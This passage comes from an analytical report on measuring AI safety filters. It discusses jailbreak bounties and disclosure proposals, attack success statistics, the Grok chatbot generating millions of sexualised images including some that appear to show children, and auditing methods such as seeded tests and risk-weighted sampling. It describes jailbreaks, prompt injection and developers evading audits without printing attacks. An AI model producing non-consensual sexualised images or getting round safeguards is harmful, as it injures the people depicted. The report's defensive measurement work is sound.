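- It could bind the finder to secrecy, which would reduce the score for discoverability.

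An attack is less likely while the jailbreak stays secret, so the lower score isn't wrong. But other people can find the same jailbreak independently, and the score would then be out of date before the company knew.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum's proposal for the Center for a New American Security, would have two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it on models across the industry and then assess it. Two of Hayum's four axes, universality and what the jailbreak unlocks, resemble Anthropic's first two. The third, diffusion, measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The fourth, depth, measures whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an AI agent's extended task. Anthropic doesn't score depth separately.

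The government would have less reason than a developer to play down a jailbreak, but that doesn't make it neutral. Earlier in 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility towards the company raised serious questions about its motives. An agency that had to grade every developer and publish its grades and reasons would be easier to trust than one that gave its evidence only verbally, as Anthropic says the government did in June.

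### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Developers often cite the hours testers spent on failed attacks as evidence of robustness. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarises the tests in Fable 5's system card. In a public bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, testers made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but two that worked only on particular tasks.

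Finding none in 1,000 hours doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the chance of finding none is:

chance of no discovery = e^(−rate × hours)

The 95% upper bound is the discovery rate at which the chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is 3 / 1,000, or one discovery per 333 hours. At that rate, ten people working 40 hours each would have about a 70% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within a week. The true rate could be far lower, but 1,000 hours without a discovery isn't enough to rule this one out.

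The two narrower jailbreaks are enough to estimate a rate as well as bound it. The estimate is one per 500 hours, with a 95% interval from about one per 140 hours to one per 4,100 hours.

These figures apply only to people like the bounty's testers. An average over 1,000 hours of mixed effort could badly underestimate what a team like the UK AI Security Institute's can do. The institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it had extended this to some multi-step actions by an AI agent, though not to long tasks from start to finish. The institute warned that this was a short trial of newly adapted methods, so the time it took does not measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards are compared with those of other models. CNAS reports that the same institute found a universal jailbreak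 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. Testers learn from their failures, and a partial bypass can shorten the search for a complete one. A thousand people who each try for an hour may never get beyond the obvious ideas, while one person working for 1,000 hours might. A developer could report a total of 1,000 hours in both cases, so it should also publish the number of testers, their experience and the most hours any one of them worked.

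Testers can fail to find a universal jailbreak in one test of a safety filter, and someone can still find one later. This happened with Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the filters that Sharma and colleagues described. In a closed bounty, invited testers spent more than an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a public challenge in February 2025, and one participant found one during roughly 3,700 hours of collective effort.

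The results don't establish that the public was better at finding bypasses than the invited testers. At the public rate of one discovery per 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours of testing would find nothing about 44% of the time. The closed result was weaker evidence than it sounded, because its 95% upper bound was one discovery per 1,000 hours, well above the public rate. The filters also differed, because Anthropic had made the public version less prone to refuse harmless requests.

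Testers with more help can do even better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government teams built an automated system that produced an effective universal jailbreak against the company's earlier safeguards. Anthropic used the finding to improve them. The test was a success for Anthropic, but a reader who judged filters only by the number of jailbreaks found would have counted it as a failure.

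### How many attempts the attacker gets

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. The finding from Bengio and colleagues that attackers succeed about half the time in ten tries concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to make it ignore its safeguards. The developers themselves reported the underlying rates, for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the ten attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the chance for each one is:

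1 − 0.5^(1/10) = 6.7%

A developer could therefore describe the same model as resisting 93% of attacks or as failing half the time. With 100 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly succeed.

The attempts may not be independent, though. If half of the attacker's goals were easy and the other half impossible, more attempts wouldn't help at all:

| Attempts allowed | Success if every attempt has a 6.7% chance | Success if half the goals always work and half never do |
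|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |

If a developer published only the ten-attempt figure, readers could not tell these cases apart. Results for one, ten and 100 attempts would show whether repeated attempts raise the chance of success.

Anthropic does state the attacker's budget in one internal test. An automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, and could return to an earlier point when a filter blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. This is a large improvement on tasks that Anthropic describes as mostly simple. If the chance of success were the same on every turn, an attacker with 4,000 turns would succeed against Fable 5 about 43% of the time.

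For Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the software that grades them, so the new results can't be compared with the 5.4%. But it also ran the revised test on Fable 5 and found the two models similarly robust. This lets readers separate a change in the test from a change in the filter.

Another launch result came from much more limited testing. An outside partner reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn cyber requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own single-turn jailbreak within hours. The institute could adapt its approach to the filter, as a determined attacker would, rather than rely on known techniques.

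### Publishing frequency, severity and time to fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports from anyone, grade them on a common scale and tell all affected developers at once. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. They base the idea on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

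Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave have experience of the present system. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, says companies listen but dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables. FAR.AI might benefit from more outside testing, but that doesn't make the complaints less credible.

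The most obvious objection is that publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and allow only a general description, released after the jailbreak is fixed or a set waiting period ends. The waiting period is difficult to set, because if a fix takes a year, a three-month wait would expose users. Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. Anthropic's new filter took less than three weeks, which supports their reply for a single technique, but nobody has shown publicly that the filter stops variants of that technique.

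Confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold statistics than to withhold prompts. A figure such as "four high-severity jailbreaks, median time to fix 12 days" gives an attacker almost no help. But current confidentiality agreements cover much more than prompts. Anthropic's bounty programme for biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing even resolved ones without the company's consent, and OpenAI's requires confidentiality about all findings and communications. Anthropic's newer cyber programme requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension.

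The three statistics would still need careful definitions. The frequency of reported bypasses depends on how many people are looking for them. A developer that invites the public to attack its model will receive more reports than one that doesn't, which could make it look worse. After June 2026, such a developer also has to consider that a report might lead the government to withdraw the model. Publishing the number of testers and the hours they spent would make comparisons between developers fairer.

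Time to fix depends on which events mark its start and end. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass by 11 June. Anthropic cut off access on 12 June, made changes that CAISI and the NSA rejected, and brought the model back on 1 July. Anthropic could report one day until users were protected or about 20 days until a fix that satisfied the government. A model that stayed online would have been exposed throughout those 20 days.

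An average time to fix can hide the worst cases. If a developer fixes nine minor jailbreaks in two days each and leaves a critical one open for 300 days, its median time to fix is two days. If it counts only closed reports, its statistics omit the critical one. The developer could also close a report by ruling that the behaviour was permitted, or never acknowledge the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits encourages developers to stay silent, because a record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

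A clearinghouse could prevent much of this, because it would record the date of each report and keep its own list of open cases. It could also retest a jailbreak and its variants before accepting that the developer had fixed it. The public would still have to trust the clearinghouse, but could compare its totals with the developer's, as it can compare NCMEC's count of abuse reports with OpenAI's. Neither total would include jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves.

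## Grok's sexualised images: a failure measured from outside

Few people outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government saw what the reported bypass got out of Fable 5, so most outsiders could only guess how serious it was. Five months before Fable 5 launched, outsiders could see another developer's safeguards fail. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photos, and it posted the results there. Researchers and journalists collected these posts and estimated how many were sexualised, without data from xAI.

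### A sample of 20,000 images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, and covers the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly on X in that period, then scaled the results up to the total. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures in the first three columns below. The last column adds the sampling error.

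| | Images in sample | Estimated total | 95% sampling range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 (65%) | 3,002,712 | 2.97–3.03 million |
| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 101 (0.5%) | 23,338 | 19,000–28,000 |

For a share p in a random sample of n images, the standard error is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p at 65% and n at 20,000, this is 0.34 percentage points, so the 95% range extends about 0.66 points, or 31,000 images, in either direction. The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on only 101 images. Chance alone could easily have made that count 82 or 123.

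Commentators have often left out this uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, and CCDH's category is wider than abuse material because it includes children in swimwear.

### Labels, definitions and what was visible

Labelling errors matter more than sampling error here. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that CCDH used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to label the images and that the model had an F1 score of 95%. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

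F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 95% could mean perfect precision and 90.5% recall, or the reverse. The true number of sexualised images is the labelled number times precision divided by recall, so it could be from 2.7 to 3.3 million. That range is about ten times as wide as the one from sampling error.

CCDH's staff checked the images of children by hand, which should have removed most false positives but could not have recovered images that the model failed to flag. If the model flagged only 80% of the images of children, the true total would be about 29,000. Judging teenagers' ages by eye is also unreliable, so the evidence supports only the claim that the images "appear to show children". CCDH separately counted about 9,900 sexualised cartoons of children.

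CCDH defined sexualised images broadly. It counted any image that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, The New York Times). Musk helped to start the craze on 31 December by sharing a Grok image of himself in a bikini, which would presumably count. xAI's own rules prohibited non-consensual nudity but may have allowed many of the bikini pictures, so the 3 million figure doesn't measure how often Grok broke those rules.

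CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images doesn't show how many were made without consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts. An AI-written summary in an incident database, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), nonetheless calls all 3 million non-consensual. Many of them surely were. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to other people's posts, according to its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). That suggests users were mostly altering other people's photos, but it doesn't show how many of the images were non-consensual.

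The estimate also leaves out everything users made privately on Grok's website and app. It may miss some public images too, if X deleted them before CCDH collected its data.

The sample did let CCDH measure removals. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January, at least a week after Grok posted them. Because there were so few of these images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 20% to 38%. For Facebook, outsiders got comparable figures only from leaked documents. X reported under EU law that its automated moderation had a recall of nearly 99% in the second half of 2025. X's figure and CCDH's cover different periods and material, but someone other than X chose the items CCDH tested.

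### The other counts

Conger and colleagues made their own estimate using image counts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. It counted over 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

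The gap between 41% and 65% is too large to be sampling error, but most of it disappears when both estimates count only images of women. Almost 2 million of CCDH's estimated 3 million sexualised images showed women, according to The Independent. That is about 43% of all Grok's images, close to the other estimate of 41%. The two teams used different samples and different models, so their agreement is good evidence that neither made a gross error. They could still share a bias, since both relied on AI models to judge what is sexual.

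Earlier counts were much rougher. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of posts in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reports that Oh estimated the sexualised share at 85%. Copyleaks, an AI-detection company, estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. AI Forensics collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and published its results in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

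| Who counted | What they counted | Share of images | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 8,300 |
| Oh | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% | 6,700 |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% | Not estimated |
| Copyleaks | Non-consensual sexualised images | Not estimated | About 60 |

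Oh found the highest share of sexualised images but a lower hourly rate than CCDH. If the 85% and the 6,700 describe the same posts, Oh's data contained about 7,900 images an hour, less than half of CCDH's average of 17,500. Either Oh picked a quiet day or the collection missed many posts. Copyleaks' figure is lower still, but the company called it conservative, counted only images it judged non-consensual, and looked at the "observed image stream" on the day the surge began. Indicator misreported Oh's 6,700 images an hour as 6,700 in 24 hours.

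The figures for children are also easy to mix up. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger, four times CCDH's 0.5%. But the 2% includes children in ordinary clothes, and Google's Gemini model judged the ages. Anyone who applied the 2% to CCDH's total would get about 92,000 images and might wrongly describe them all as sexualised. AI Forensics also said its collection was not exhaustive. Most of the collection predates the surge, so it is a poor basis for estimating totals in January.

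### Retesting the restrictions

In early January, X told reporters that it removed illegal content and permanently suspended accounts, and that prompting Grok to make illegal content would have the same consequences as uploading it. On 8 or 9 January, depending on the report, X then limited image requests so that only paying users could make them to Grok's account. On 14 January it said that nobody, paying or not, could use the account to edit images to show real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X applied this ban worldwide, but blocked the generation of new images of real people in such clothing only where such images are illegal.

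The first restriction reduced the number of sexualised images, but paying users could still undress people in images, as Futurism pointed out. Non-subscribers could do the same with X's editing feature, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).

After the second, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Whether that counts as a fix depends on the definition of a sexualised image. A researcher who counted only bikinis would report near-complete success, but CCDH's definition includes all swimwear, so switching from bikinis to one-pieces would not change its estimate.

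AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January and reported a fall to below 10%, apparently in the share of images showing people in minimal attire, which had been 53%. The total number of images had also fallen, so the number of revealing ones must have dropped even more steeply than the share. The retest ended on the day X announced the second restriction, so the fall was probably due more to the first restriction, or to changes X hadn't announced, than to the second.

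A lower share of revealing images could mean that Grok refused more requests or that users made fewer of them. On X, outsiders could tell which, because most requests are public posts too. AI Forensics had already collected 50,000 requests. Comparing the share of undressing requests that Grok fulfilled before and after each restriction would show how much the safeguard had improved.

A fall on X is also weak evidence of a fall overall, because users could have moved to Grok's website or app. AI Forensics found that these would produce far more explicit images than Grok's account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok output that seemed to show minors, and it passed this output to the French authorities.

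In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found such images still on the Grok platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters as finding that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented. These findings show that the safeguards were incomplete, but a handful of successful prompts can't show whether failures had become ten or a thousand times rarer. Measuring that would require repeating CCDH's sample with the same definition.

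### Where the regulators' cases stand

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. When X announced its second restriction, Ofcom (2026) welcomed it but kept the case open. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, Ofcom planned to test Grok on X in February and March with its own accounts and devices.

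Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, gives no results from those tests. Ofcom found that some unverified accounts could see pornography that X's age checks should have blocked, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom has since narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and has not issued a provisional finding. It aims to publish another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

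According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, the European Commission also opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which take precedence over national regulators' action on the same suspected breaches. In early December 2026, Vergnolle described that investigation as a continuing test of whether the EU can enforce its rules. So nearly a year after outsiders published their estimates, neither regulator had decided whether X had broken the law.

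### Why this doesn't work for private chats

CCDH could make its estimate because Grok's account posted its output publicly, so outsiders could count the posts, draw a random sample and look at the images. The EU's database of moderation decisions lets outsiders count and sample its entries, but it doesn't include the content. YouTube's prevalence estimates also use a count, a random sample and a review of the content, but only YouTube can draw the sample.

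Even public sampling depends on what the platform tolerates. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch's research on such images.

Outsiders have neither a total count nor a sample of private chats. They can send their own prompts to Grok's app, as researchers did with Fable 5, and learn what it will produce, but not how often other people ask for it. A developer could therefore prevent this kind of measurement by moving image generation from public replies to private chats, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

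The law has similar gaps. Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Katten explains that the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

To replace public sampling, an independent auditor or regulator would need to draw its own random sample from all of a developer's private traffic, see the content, and know how much traffic there was in total. Regulators can already compel companies to hand over some information. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies failed to persuade a court that Ofcom's requests for data on their moderation were disproportionately burdensome.

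A simple random sample would still be too small to measure rarer kinds of misuse. CCDH needed only 20,000 images because nearly two-thirds of them were sexualised, and it found just 101 sexualised images of children. To measure rarer misuse, an auditor would have to sample by risk, as YouTube does, which would require the developer's risk scores as well as its traffic.

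## Proposals for metrics that an outsider could check

Outsiders need either the developer's cooperation or their own test requests to measure how well safeguards work in private chats. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* that AI developers publish regular reports like those of social media companies, but with stricter rules about the contents.

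"Foundation Model Transparency Reports" proposes keeping three features of social media platforms' transparency reports, which put information in one place, give it a fixed structure and, at their best, explain its context. It adds three features that those reports usually lack: someone outside the company decides what goes into the report, every company reports the same indicators, and each figure comes with the method behind it. Under the proposal, a developer that withholds a figure should still list the indicator, so that readers notice the gap, and preferably explain why.

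Bommasani and colleagues also distinguish the violations a developer detects from all that occur. To estimate the total, developers would have to sample traffic, as platforms do to measure how common violations are. Bommasani and colleagues concede that platforms rarely give outsiders enough access to confirm published figures, so a longer list of indicators would not be enough to make the figures checkable.

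Developers have been slow to disclose even basic information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Their average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Stricter scoring may explain part of the fall, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. On average, the companies met 25% of the indicators about how people use their models. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their risk mitigations worked, and none published the code and prompts needed to repeat them.

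The index gives credit for disclosing a figure, whether or not it is informative. One indicator covers statistics on how a company enforces its usage policy. Anthropic met every indicator in that category, presumably by publishing its ban totals, which show very little about safety.

Publishing test prompts can be useful, but it also lets developers train a safety filter on them and lets attackers study them. An outsider can avoid both problems by keeping the prompts secret.

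### Seeded tests

An auditor can estimate recall by sending a filter requests that should trigger it and counting how many do. Germany's youth-protection testers did something similar in 2016 when they reported illegal posts and counted removals. For an AI model, a test could work like this:

1. Specialists who don't work for the developer write 300 requests that its rules clearly forbid, and agree on the correct response to each.
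2. The auditor gives a regulator a cryptographic hash of the list. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the list, so the auditor can't later drop inconvenient cases.
3. Over a month, the auditor sends the requests from ordinary-looking accounts, mixed with harmless ones.
4. The developer hands over its filter logs for the month, and only then does the auditor reveal which requests were tests.
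5. The auditor counts how many of the 300 the filter flagged.

If the filter flagged 285, its estimated recall is 285 / 300, or 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. The interval covers only the luck of the draw among requests like these. It doesn't cover the possibility that real attackers send different ones, as this invented breakdown shows:

| Kind of request | Seeded | Flagged | Recall |
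|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 150 | 150 | 100% |
| Published jailbreaks | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| New attacks by skilled testers | 50 | 37 | 74% |
| All | 300 | 285 | 95% |

If half of real attacks were new and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, the same filter would have a recall of about 87%. An auditor should therefore publish the breakdown by kind of attack and note that 50 new attacks are too few for a precise estimate. The interval for new attacks runs from about 60% to 84%.

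Even a small seeded test is far more sensitive to a drop in recall than an activation count is. In the worked example at the start of this reference, recall fell from 90% to 45%, but daily activations fell by less than 1%. With 300 seeded requests, the number flagged would fall from about 270 to about 135.

A seeded test also checks the filter that is running in the product. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that some companies' protections against biological misuse seemed adequate if enabled, but that it was unclear whether the companies always enabled them. Unlike a laboratory test of the filter, test requests sent at random times through every product can settle this.

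The developer must not be able to recognise the auditor's requests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cites Volkswagen as a warning, because its cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A developer could similarly detect an audit and adjust its filters if all the test requests came from one auditor's account or arrived in the last week of each quarter.

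Seeding doesn't suit some harms. Child abuse images are illegal even to possess, so an auditor would need a different method for those. When a filter misses a request about weapons, the auditor may receive a dangerous answer and has to store it securely. Auditors also need a promise that the developer won't sue them for breaking its usage policy. Wan and colleagues include an indicator for whether a company discloses its position on such good-faith research.

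The auditor should also seed harmless requests to measure false positives. Harmless questions close to forbidden subjects, such as the medical questions that outside researchers put to Fable 5, are more useful than ordinary ones, because a filter with a 0.5% false positive rate would flag only one or two of 300 ordinary requests. The measured rate would then apply to borderline questions, not to all traffic.

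### Reviewing unflagged traffic

A seeded test measures recall but can't show how many harmful requests real users send. If reviewers confirm that 90 of a day's flagged requests were harmful, the filter missed about five others if its recall is 95% and about 32 if its recall is 74%. Reviewers would have to check the traffic that the filter let through to find out which estimate is closer.

In the earlier worked example, the filter missed about 10 harmful requests in a million, so a uniform sample of 10,000 requests would contain 0.1 of them on average. At a minute per request, reviewers would spend 167 hours and usually find none of the missed requests.

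Reviewers can find more by sampling according to risk, as YouTube does for its violative view rate. An auditor can divide the unflagged requests into bands by filter score and read a larger share of the bands closest to the threshold. In this invented example, reviewers again read 10,000 requests:

| Filter score | Unflagged requests | Harmful requests missed | Requests read | Weight of each find |
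|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 7 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Middle | 95,000 | 2 | 3,800 | 25 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1 | 1,200 | 750 |

The weights correct for the uneven sampling. Reviewers read one in 25 of the middle band, so each harmful request they find there stands for 25:

estimated misses = sum over bands of (requests in band / requests read) × harmful requests found

Over many repetitions the estimates average 10, the true number of misses, but a single estimate can be well off. About 92% of the time, reviewers would find only the seven misses in the top band and report a total of seven. Most of the remaining times, they would also find one in the middle band and report 32. If the filter correctly flagged 90 harmful requests, its true recall would be 90%, but its estimated recall would be 93% with seven reported misses and 74% with 32.

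The low band is the biggest weakness. If an auditor checks 1,200 requests from a band of 900,000 and finds no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3 / 1,200, or about 2,250 misses across the band. A successful jailbreak may well end up in this band, because it works by making a harmful request look harmless to the filter. An auditor should also use signals that the filter doesn't, such as a different model's score or the account's history.

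Dobi and colleagues use a smoother version of the same method at Pinterest. Instead of bands, they give each item its own chance of selection, which rises with its number of views and its risk score. For chat requests, the number of views can be left out:

sampling weight = risk score^γ + ε

The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours risky items. In the paper's simulations, values between 0.5 and 2 worked well, and higher values quickly made the estimates worse. The small constant ε gives even items with a score of zero some chance of selection. Each sampled item then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The estimate stays comparable when the company changes its enforcement threshold, because the scores affect only which items are labelled.

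Labelling with language models makes larger samples affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that it costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times as fast. But if the model wrongly marked one harmless request in 10,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms in a million requests, compared with 10 real misses, so people would have to confirm everything it marked. At Pinterest, when the estimate changes suspiciously, policy experts check the flagged items that influence it most. The same check would be essential here, because one mistaken label in the low band would add 750 misses to the estimate.

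This kind of review seriously intrudes on users' privacy. Reviewers in the example would read nearly 10,000 harmless private conversations to find seven harmful ones. A developer could reduce the intrusion by removing names, using a language model to screen the sample first, and having auditors work on the developer's systems without taking copies. It could also exclude customers whose contracts forbid retaining their data, but should then publish the share of traffic it excluded, because misuse could be concentrated there.

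### Results with and without safeguards

Recall doesn't measure how much harm the missed requests could do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers test each model with and without its safeguards. The version without safeguards should comply with every request it can fulfill and be at least as capable as the public version on harmless tasks. Developers may have to build this version specially, because they often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time.

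Suppose two protected models each complete 12 of 300 harmful tasks. Without safeguards, one completes 240 and the other 15. The safeguards prevent 95% of what the first model could do and 20% of what the second could. The identical results with safeguards conceal that a new jailbreak would be far more dangerous on the first model. Bowen and colleagues draw these conclusions from the four possible combinations:

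| Dangerous without safeguards? | Refuses harmful requests? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Reliably | Probably safe to release, even with downloadable weights |
| No | Often fails to | May be safe to release, but more capable successors need better safeguards |
| Yes | Reliably | May be safe as a restricted online service if the developer protects the weights from theft |
| Yes | Often fails to | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

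Few of the company reports reviewed gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for its o1 model, Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic reported results for a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version refused. Outside evaluators mostly tested the protected versions, possibly because they couldn't get access to the others. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would now be convenient to compare because they are the same model with different filters.

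Tests should also measure each layer separately. Suppose that, of the 240 tasks the unprotected model completes, 60 succeed when only the model's own refusals are active and 24 succeed when only the filter is. If the two layers failed independently, about six tasks would get past both (240 × 25% × 10%). If 12 do, attacks that get past one layer are more likely to get past the other, and the filter adds less protection than its results alone suggest.

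*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, suggests testing safeguard components separately when testing them all together is impractical, then combining the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow attackers down. Multiplying the components' failure rates would underestimate the overall failure rate if the components share weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members test safeguards both individually and in combination.

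### What the reporting standards require

The AI Security Institute's principles have five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against which attackers, lists the safeguards it plans to use, documents evidence that they are sufficient, and schedules regular reassessments. It then argues that the evidence and the schedule are enough. The institute recommends having third parties critique this argument and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. The principles allow seeded tests but don't prescribe a metric that readers could compare across companies.

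STREAM sets out what developers should publish about tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and many of its requirements would also suit tests of filters. A report must give the number of test items, how the developer scored them, the exact model version and which safeguards were active. It must also include the statistical uncertainty, results under alternative conditions and the findings that would have changed the developer's conclusion. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer gives it to an independent third party, whose statement appears in the report.

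McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could describe an easy test perfectly. A seeded test would make this harder because the auditor would control the requests.

Evidence from capability tests shows why a second measurement is worthwhile. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Test settings vary, so these differences don't prove that anyone cheated, but they limit what a reader can infer from a single report.

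### Criteria from reasoning monitorability

A report from November 2026 offers a way to choose between candidate metrics. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, consider how well people can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. They scored 21 candidate disclosures from one to five on each of five criteria:

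- how informative the figure is
- whether a validated way to measure it exists
- whether a third party could verify it without trusting the developer
- how easily the developer could collect it
- how willing developers would be to publish it

The criteria apply well to safety filters, but adding up the scores could be misleading. An activation count would get full marks for measurement, collection and probably willingness. Even with the lowest possible marks for informativeness and verifiability, it would score 17 out of 25, more than the 16 for one of the indicators Davies and Bearman chose, the improvement in monitoring from reading the chain of thought. They partly avoid the problem by choosing the best indicator for each condition that monitoring depends on, and by preferring direct measures in a tie. For filters, it would be safer to require a minimum score for informativeness and verifiability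 before considering the other criteria.

Their indicator for detection, the share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor in standard scenarios, is close to what a filter report needs. It comes with a description of any important differences between the monitor tested and the one in use. They also want qualified third parties to have access to the raw chains of thought, because nobody can reproduce the other figures without that access.

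The proposals call for reporting every quarter or with each new model. Quarterly reporting is better for filters because they can change more often than the model does. Anthropic replaced two of Fable 5's filters within two months of its launch.

### Logs, definitions and auditors

Most of these checks rely on the developer's logs, which the developer could edit after learning which requests were tests. To guard against this, the developer can give the auditor a hash of each day's log at the end of that day. The hash reveals nothing about users, but any later change to the log would produce a different one. The hash can't show that the original log was complete. The seeded requests help the auditor check this, because all of them should appear in the log.

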